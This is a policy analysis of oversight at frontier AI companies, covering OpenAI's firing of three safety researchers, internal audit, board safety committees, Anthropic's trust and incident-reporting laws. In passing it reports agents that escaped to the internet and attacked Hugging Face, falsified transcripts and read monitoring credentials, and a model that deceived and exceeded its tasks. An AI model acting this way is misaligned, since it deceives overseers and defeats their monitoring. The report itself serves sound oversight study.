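They had been arguing inside the company about its models' written reasoning, which both safety staff and the Hugging Face investigators relied on. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, where people and monitors can read it. Some new designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally, which may make it more capable but leaves less to read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, republishing a Wall Street Journal story, reports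 that Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, to whom he sent a version without company secrets.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". The company began looking for a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate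 meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them and put none in writing. Korbak said the company's head of safety told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he objected that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was accused of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company did not object to the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

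All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three bodies with safety oversight roles at OpenAI: the directors' Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking to outsiders, with written rules on how to do so. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated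 their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers about monitoring and outside assessors, but declined to discuss the individual cases further.

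OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The public therefore doesn't know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether any harm resulted. OpenAI later said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers had addressed their letter to a committee of directors, but the company's public reply did not mention any review by directors. The committee could ask for the evidence without making it public.

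The secrecy could have innocent explanations. Employers often keep personnel matters private, and a detailed account might reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect. The company also had reason to worry about spying, since police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings. Balesni later said part of him wished the cause had been only a badly run investigation by overtired people after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

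But the dismissals' effect on other employees does not depend much on who is right. Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for a serious leak, staff who have leaked nothing cannot know that they are safe. Hindustan Times quotes Korbak as saying that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is hearsay from someone with a grievance, though it would be surprising if nobody had become more careful. An assessor who can inspect every system may still miss a problem that an employee would otherwise have mentioned informally.

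The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but it did not do so immediately. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had again redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and the "Right to Warn"

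In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator Zvi, discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to some of the directors after a security incident. He said managers were unhappy about this, and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning and later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

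The alleged leak was a safety brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He said it was harmless and that sharing such documents for comment was normal. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner's claim about the memo is more troubling than the argument over the document. Sending confidential information to a director does not disclose it outside the company, and directors can hardly oversee security if staff may not tell them about it. If his account is accurate, managers punished him for giving the board information without going through them. A company could reasonably ask staff to tell a manager first, but it could not reasonably let the manager decide whether the board is told. This is still only his account of a private conversation, and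 OpenAI denies the most important part.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused, even shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and would stop using the terms, and it released most former employees from their promises.

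In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after that process failed, as long as those staff avoided revealing trade secrets unnecessarily. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline three months earlier, but the signatories wanted a way to reach people outside the company too.

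Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the whistleblowers for offering few details about the dangers. The criticism was fair, but people who believe they are bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily answer it, because the details that would make their warnings convincing might also break those agreements.

### When the danger is also a trade secret

The dispute over Astra shows how hard it can be to separate safety information from trade secrets. A model's design is among a company's most valuable secrets. If the design also makes the model harder to monitor, an outsider may need to know about it to judge whether the company's safeguards still work. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep such information from competitors, but a rule that does this can also keep it from the people checking the company.

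Through informal channels, a researcher can ask an outside expert in minutes whether a worry makes sense, without first persuading a manager that it deserves a meeting. But disappearing messages leave no record, which could conceal a leak and also makes it harder for an innocent researcher to prove that there was none. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's directors by disappearing email in 2023 because he feared leaks. The researchers say OpenAI gave its reasons for the 2026 dismissals only orally, which would also leave gaps in the record.

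Clear written rules would help both sides. In October Anthropic said its staff should share information with METR, except in certain categories that included model designs. Under that rule, an employee could tell METR about a failed test without guessing whether it was allowed. But the rule would not have settled the argument over Astra, which was about the kind of information it excludes. Someone with that worry would still need a safe way to reach a director, or an assessor the company trusts with its designs.

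## Internal audit, board safety committees and Anthropic's trust

A researcher who wants to take a worry to a director needs a route that managers do not control. A company can provide one by hiring internal auditors who report to the board, or by forming a committee of directors to oversee safety. Anthropic has also given an outside trust the right to elect directors. How much any of these bodies can learn and do depends mainly on four things:

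- who chooses what it sees;
- who can dismiss the people who report to it;
- whether its members can question staff without management;
- whether it can stop a release.

A committee with the power to stop a release will rarely use it if the executives who want the release write all its briefing papers. Auditors who can question anyone may find a problem but be unable to stop the release.

### Two reports to the board

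Many banks and other large companies manage risk using the Three Lines Model, which Schuett wants AI developers to adopt. Under it, the people who make and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security help, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors, who do neither job, check how well everyone else manages risk and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. At a frontier developer, researchers would train the model, a safety team would test it, and auditors would examine how the safety team reached its conclusions.

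The board would then get two reports, one from a chief risk officer on how large the risks are and one from the head of internal audit on how far to trust that assessment. The head of internal audit might point out, for example, that the officer's method is flawed.

The audit report can change what directors should conclude from the risk report. Suppose the directors think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the safety team then reports that it passed every test. Suppose safe models always pass. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, the chance of danger falls to about 2%. If they catch only 30%, it falls to about 15%. The safety team could send the directors the same page in both cases, and only somebody who had examined the tests could tell them which case applied.

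Schuett's auditors would sit in on discussions of worrying results, challenge convenient interpretations and ask why the company does not run certain tests. They could hire outside hackers to probe the company's security. They would also attend meetings and interview people to find out whether staff follow the safety framework or only appear to. Otherwise a board might believe the framework works when the company has never put parts of it into practice.

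He also suggests that whistleblowers could go to the auditors. An engineer might think a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and her boss might threaten to fire her for saying so. The auditors don't work for her boss, and because they are part of the company, she can talk to them without taking its secrets outside. They could then inform the board. This would have suited the OpenAI researchers' worry about Astra, which involved both a possible danger and a trade secret. Schuett acknowledges that auditors don't usually do this job.

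Internal auditors would be well placed to gather safety information, because they propose what to examine, subject to the board's approval, and can question staff themselves. Their profession's standards also give the board authority to appoint and remove the head of internal audit. But auditors cannot stop a release, so their effect depends on what the directors do with their findings. Schuett concluded from public information in 2024 that the leading developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

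### What auditors would examine, and how often

Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options.

Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of a model checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts and its findings go out of date quickly. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Such an audit at OpenAI might have revealed that the automated monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

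An audit of decision-making checks who can approve a release and whether warnings reach them. It is the cheapest of these audits, and its findings stay valid the longest. However, it can produce a reassuring report about a company whose safeguards don't work. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

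What auditors can conclude also depends on what they see.

| Type of information | Examples | What auditors can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a safeguard is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures in practice |
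| Technical | Logs, test results, the model itself | How the model and its safeguards behave |

Operational information matters most for finding filtered warnings. Board minutes and policies would not have led an auditor to the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in late May, but an interview might have. Technical access carries the greatest security risk, because a thief who obtained a model could misuse it. A company can reduce that risk without refusing access. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. When auditors cannot get what they need, under professional standards they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why. Directors who see that phrase should ask what the company withheld.

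Employees who audit their own company know it well and can review confidential information without it leaving the company. But outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially, and an auditor hired from the safety team could end up checking safeguards they designed. A waiting period before such work would help. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the company consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and did most of the work itself by 2024.

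Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models were coming out about every 110 days, so a developer releasing at that pace would put out three models between audits. Quarterly audits would keep the findings more current, but interviews and document requests would take safety staff away from their work.

Auditors can also do a rapid review of a single problem in six to eight weeks, but that is too slow for some AI incidents. If OpenAI had ordered one as soon as its staff saw the message board, the auditors would have finished at about the time of the attack or after it. Automated checks could confirm every day that monitors are running on every test, although someone would have to verify that the checks themselves work.

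### Whether auditors stay independent

Schuett concedes that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. He cites several studies of the problem, including a 2013 study in which Mélanie Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public administration and found that they acted mainly as helpers and protectors of the top manager.

An experiment published in 2010 by Carolyn Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose casts doubt on having internal auditors report directly to the audit committee. When experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud, those who expected to report to the committee gave lower assessments than those who expected to report to management. They apparently thought it was more dangerous for them personally to report a high figure directly to the directors.

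This is the opposite of what the Three Lines Model is supposed to achieve. Auditors work near the managers every day and may later want a job from them, while the directors visit a few times a year. A board that wants candid reports probably also has to control its auditors' pay and promotion, and meet them without managers present. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when their funding came from the programmes they checked.

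Managers can also fail to act on a candid audit. In 1994 the internal auditors of Barings Bank pointed out that Nick Leeson, who ran its trading in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades. Managers did not separate the two jobs in time, and the losses he was hiding destroyed the bank in February 1995.

Schuett cites other studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That may be partly because careful companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. He also expects internal audit to cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks the delay would have been good for society and possibly for OpenAI. The shortage of people who know both auditing and AI is a harder problem, because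 an auditor who doesn't understand a test can be independent and still miss what is wrong with it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board instead chose a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024. Its four directors were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five staff members joined them, including the heads of security and safety systems. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

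Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, six months after an earlier board had dismissed him for a lack of candour. Fortune (2024) said his role might attract scrutiny, since former employees had just criticised the company's priorities. The staff members brought knowledge that the directors other than Altman lacked, but any who disagreed with him in a meeting would have been contradicting their boss.

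In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and OpenAI made it independent of management. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

The committee still depended on management for much of its information. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), "company leadership" would brief it on the safety tests for major models. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments and on problems after release, and have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. Those conversations could be its best protection against filtering, but that depends largely on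 whether its members pick the representatives and whether an executive sits in, which OpenAI did not specify.

Management can also dismiss the people who brief the committee. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, citing The Information, reports that in 2026 OpenAI put its safety team under its research chief, Mark Chen, and its security team under its president, Greg Brockman. If so, the head of safety answers to the executive whose models the safety team is supposed to judge. NASA's engineers were in much the same position before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority.

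### Terms agreed with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) gives it powers over the company, including the power to halt a release even when the model is within the limits of OpenAI's own safety framework. Directors with such a power could have held back the earlier hypothetical model, which passed under the standard prompt but got 57 questions right with a search tool. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the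 shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also warn California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

The memorandum improves the committee's access to information, but mainly through its chair, Kolter, who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information its directors receive. If executives don't tell those directors about a problem, he won't learn about it this way.

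Another clause, which might help more, requires the company to provide employees and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could perhaps use this clause to obtain its own technical staff and question the company's researchers directly. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises the restructuring, reported that as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are all part-time directors.

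The boards also overlap almost completely. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports. Ten months later, Kolter was still the only one. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, and each ran a company that was a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website.

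Directors who sit on both boards hear what the company's executives say, which is an advantage. But it also means the nonprofit's directors are mostly checking decisions they made themselves in their other role. The memorandum requires them to have annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

In 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making models behave as people intend, and he later advised the US government's AI testing centre. A member with this background is more likely to notice a weak test or a missing result than a director who has never run a test. But he joined both boards, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, so he does not fill the second place for a director who serves only the nonprofit.

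### Delayed releases and GPT-6.1 Astra

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In an interview soon afterwards, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality (The Independent, *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

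In 2026, he said under oath during Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But the testimony doesn't establish which models were involved or who first spotted the problems. If executives brought those problems to the committee themselves, the delays are weak evidence that it would hear about one they preferred to hide.

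In late September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

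Neither account mentions the committee, which may have demanded the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Astra cannot be one of the two delays in Kolter's testimony, because he testified months earlier. The case shows that a warning from researchers can stop a release at OpenAI, at least when the company is under intense public pressure. It doesn't show that the directors have their own view of the tests, because managers who agreed with the researchers could have delayed the release without the committee overruling them.

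The committee's power to halt releases was of little use in the Hugging Face incident, which involved a research prototype. But under the memorandum, the committee is also to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including in the development of models. Read broadly, that right could cover the decision to restart the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it. Even a broad right would have helped only if somebody had told the committee that the agents had already reached the internet.

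### Anthropic's internal reports and trust

Anthropic divides oversight among an executive, its board and the trust. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, puts an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of compliance. Under the October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since revised, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to this officer. The officer had to inform the board of confirmed, serious cases and overall trends. Complaints about the officer's conduct could go to a director instead.

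This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because the officer decides which cases are confirmed and serious, and therefore which ones the directors hear about individually. When Anthropic introduced these rules, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Under the Three Lines Model, someone who helps direct the building of AI models would not also judge whether the builders had broken the rules. Directors could guard against an honest mistake by seeing a list of every complaint, including those the officer had dismissed.

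Anthropic has also tried something close to Schuett's pair of reports. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Its internal stress-testing team reviewed the report, and so did METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist of Anthropic's assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence itself. It then assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Readers could therefore see both Anthropic's assessment and an outsider's opinion of it, although METR had to trust much of what Anthropic told it.

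Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove company directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first choose one of five directors, and this number was to rise to three, a majority, as time passed and the company met certain milestones. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

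An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust's strength depends largely on which stockholders could do this and how many would have to agree.

The trustees are meant to balance the public's interests against the stockholders'. If the critique is right, stockholders could overrule them when those interests conflict. The trust would then be a weaker check than it looks because it would depend on the stockholders' consent, even if they have no present wish to remove it.

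The trust is even further from the tests than the directors are. By the time a result reaches the trustees, it may have passed through a team lead, several executives and the board. The trustees can remove a director who keeps them uninformed, but they have no comparable power over the executives who inform that director. *The Filing*, from the commentary blog thesythesis.ai, says that the trust can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If that is right, that power may do more to counter filtering than the power to elect directors, because the trustees would no longer have to judge a report by how convincing it sounds.

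Electing directors is also a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, replace enough directors and rely on the new ones to overrule the chief executive, all before the launch. OpenAI's committee can act in a single meeting. The trust is better suited to correcting a board that has gradually stopped asking difficult questions over several years, because it can choose directors who will ask them. Delaware law gives every director a right to inspect company records for purposes related to the job.

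### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to large listed companies, which normally have internal auditors, but those auditors may not examine AI models. Boeing's audit committee, for example, concentrated on finance. Directors who also oversee advertising, data centres and consumer products may have less time for one model's test results than directors of a company that mainly develops AI.

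In 2024 Schuett found that Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. He saw no sign of a team responsible for all the company's risks together. An internal council can bring researchers' concerns to executives, but it does not give the directors of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, a separate source of information.

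Meta's directors have less power over their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace them if they tried to block a release he wanted. Even if an auditor gave the board an accurate and alarming report, Zuckerberg would still decide whether to go ahead with the release.

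## Laws that require companies to report to government

A government can act against a company when its board cannot or will not address a danger, but only if officials know about the danger. AI companies used to decide largely for themselves what to tell governments. California and the European Union now require companies to report certain incidents and risks, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. How much officials learn depends mainly on which events the laws cover and when a company is legally considered to know about them.

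### Who must report, and what counts

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

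The three laws apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though only those with annual revenue above $500 million face fines for failing to report. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
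- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

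This bar is high enough that a company usually doesn't have to report even an alarming near miss unless a model was deceiving its developer. According to National Law Review, the list of reportable incidents that New York's legislators first passed also included critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model, but the final version left these out.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Companies can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, according to *Brussels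 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The code, as published in July 2025, calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
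| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
| Internal models | Covered | Covered if partly developed or run in New York | Covered | Disputed |
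| Who signs the report | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of annual sales, for misleading answers to the Commission |

In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

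Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally, which gives them a reason to question their staff before signing. An AI company can file an incident report without any executive certifying it.

### SB 53's channel to the directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to give some employees a route to their own directors, which works in four steps:

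1. An employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents submits a report, anonymously if they wish. They must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.
2. Every month, the company tells that employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
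3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person.

The third step is unusual because the company must share "the disclosures", not a summary of them. On a plain reading, directors should see what the employee wrote, including complaints that managers thought were trivial. Anthropic's 2024 rule, which had an executive tell the board about confirmed, serious cases and overall trends, would not meet this requirement by itself.

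But the company chooses who runs the channel, and it could choose someone who works for the accused executive. Under the fourth step, the company no longer has to show the accused a report, but it isn't plainly forbidden to. Quarterly sharing is also slow. If the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May 2026 had reported it through this channel, the directors might not have heard until late August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

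SB 53 was already in force when two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. An ordinary email does not necessarily count as a report through the law's internal reporting channel, so the company may have had no duty under this rule to show the emails to directors. If the employees had used the channel, and their jobs and concerns had qualified, the directors should have received both the warning and the executives' answer. The choice of channel could therefore matter a good deal to anyone who expects executives to reject a warning.

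### Protection for employees who go outside

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing these employees for taking qualifying concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also protects reports to a superior or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. A dismissed employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a considerable advantage for the employee, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

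California's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' incident reports, but it is not on the list of protected recipients. The state's general whistleblower law may cover a report to it. Outside experts are not on the list either, so the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could probably not have relied on this rule to defend their conversations with METR. Illinois copied most of California's protections and added its emergency management agency to the list. The first version of New York's law protected employees from retaliation, but the final version does not include that section.

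U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would give federal protection from retaliation to people who report AI security weaknesses or legal violations.

The European Commission already has a Whistleblower Tool that lets technology workers report possible violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. These reports bypass everyone at the company. However, an employee in San Francisco would probably still depend on American law for protection if the company identified and dismissed them.

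### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has a similar rule, but its new office must agree to any other schedule.

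A company can't easily avoid the duty by not assessing risks, because its published safety framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state can fine the company for not following the framework.

Because summaries are due on a regular schedule, officials can notice when one is missing. But SB 53 does not require companies to list the models they use internally, so a summary could leave out a research prototype without anyone at the state office knowing it existed. The office also receives conclusions without the evidence behind them, and SB 53 gives it no explicit power to demand the full assessment.

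### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves.

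The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises.

The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have enough power to do their jobs. The lead auditor signs the report, so at least one named person outside the company has a reason to question a reassuring summary.

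The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it, and may redact the copy that state officials see. The audit does not directly cover the law's separate section on incident reporting, but an auditor could find that a developer had not followed its own framework for identifying incidents, the stage at which unreported incidents are most likely to be missed.

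### The Hugging Face dates under each law

Suppose all four laws had been fully in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026.

It is doubtful that this was a critical safety incident under the American laws. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the laws describe, but nobody has reported any injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The incident could still meet the fourth definition, which covers a model deceiving its developer. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and The Next Web reports that they read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert in June.

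OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company. They could also argue that the test encouraged hacking, but this point is weak because a test of hacking is not designed to provoke deception of the developer. Finally, they could argue that the behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. That is a matter of judgment, and the company makes that judgment first. A California official said that the hack fell below the state's reporting threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York abandoned would have made it much easier to decide whether the incident had to be reported, since the escape looks like a critical failure of technical controls.

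If the fourth definition did apply, the deadline would depend on what the company knew and when. The table shows what the deadline would have been if the reporting period had started on each date, taking 29 May as an example of "late May".

| What would start the clock | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access (29 May) | 13 June | 1 June |
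| On-call staff trace an alert to the message board (27 June) | 12 July | 30 June |
| Responders find an administrator-level break-in (5 July) | 20 July | 8 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | 4 August | 23 July |

The first two sightings may not have been serious enough by themselves to require a report. But depending on which row a court chose, the company's report to California could have been due a month before the attack or three weeks after it.

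SB 53's reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, but the law does not define "discovering". If a company discovers an incident only when somebody with authority recognises it as one, the period doesn't start until staff report the problem internally. Filtering would then delay both the warning and the legal deadline, and a company with poor internal reporting would get more time than one whose engineers spoke up immediately. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company. That would start the period earlier, but it is less clear what happens when two teams each know half the facts.

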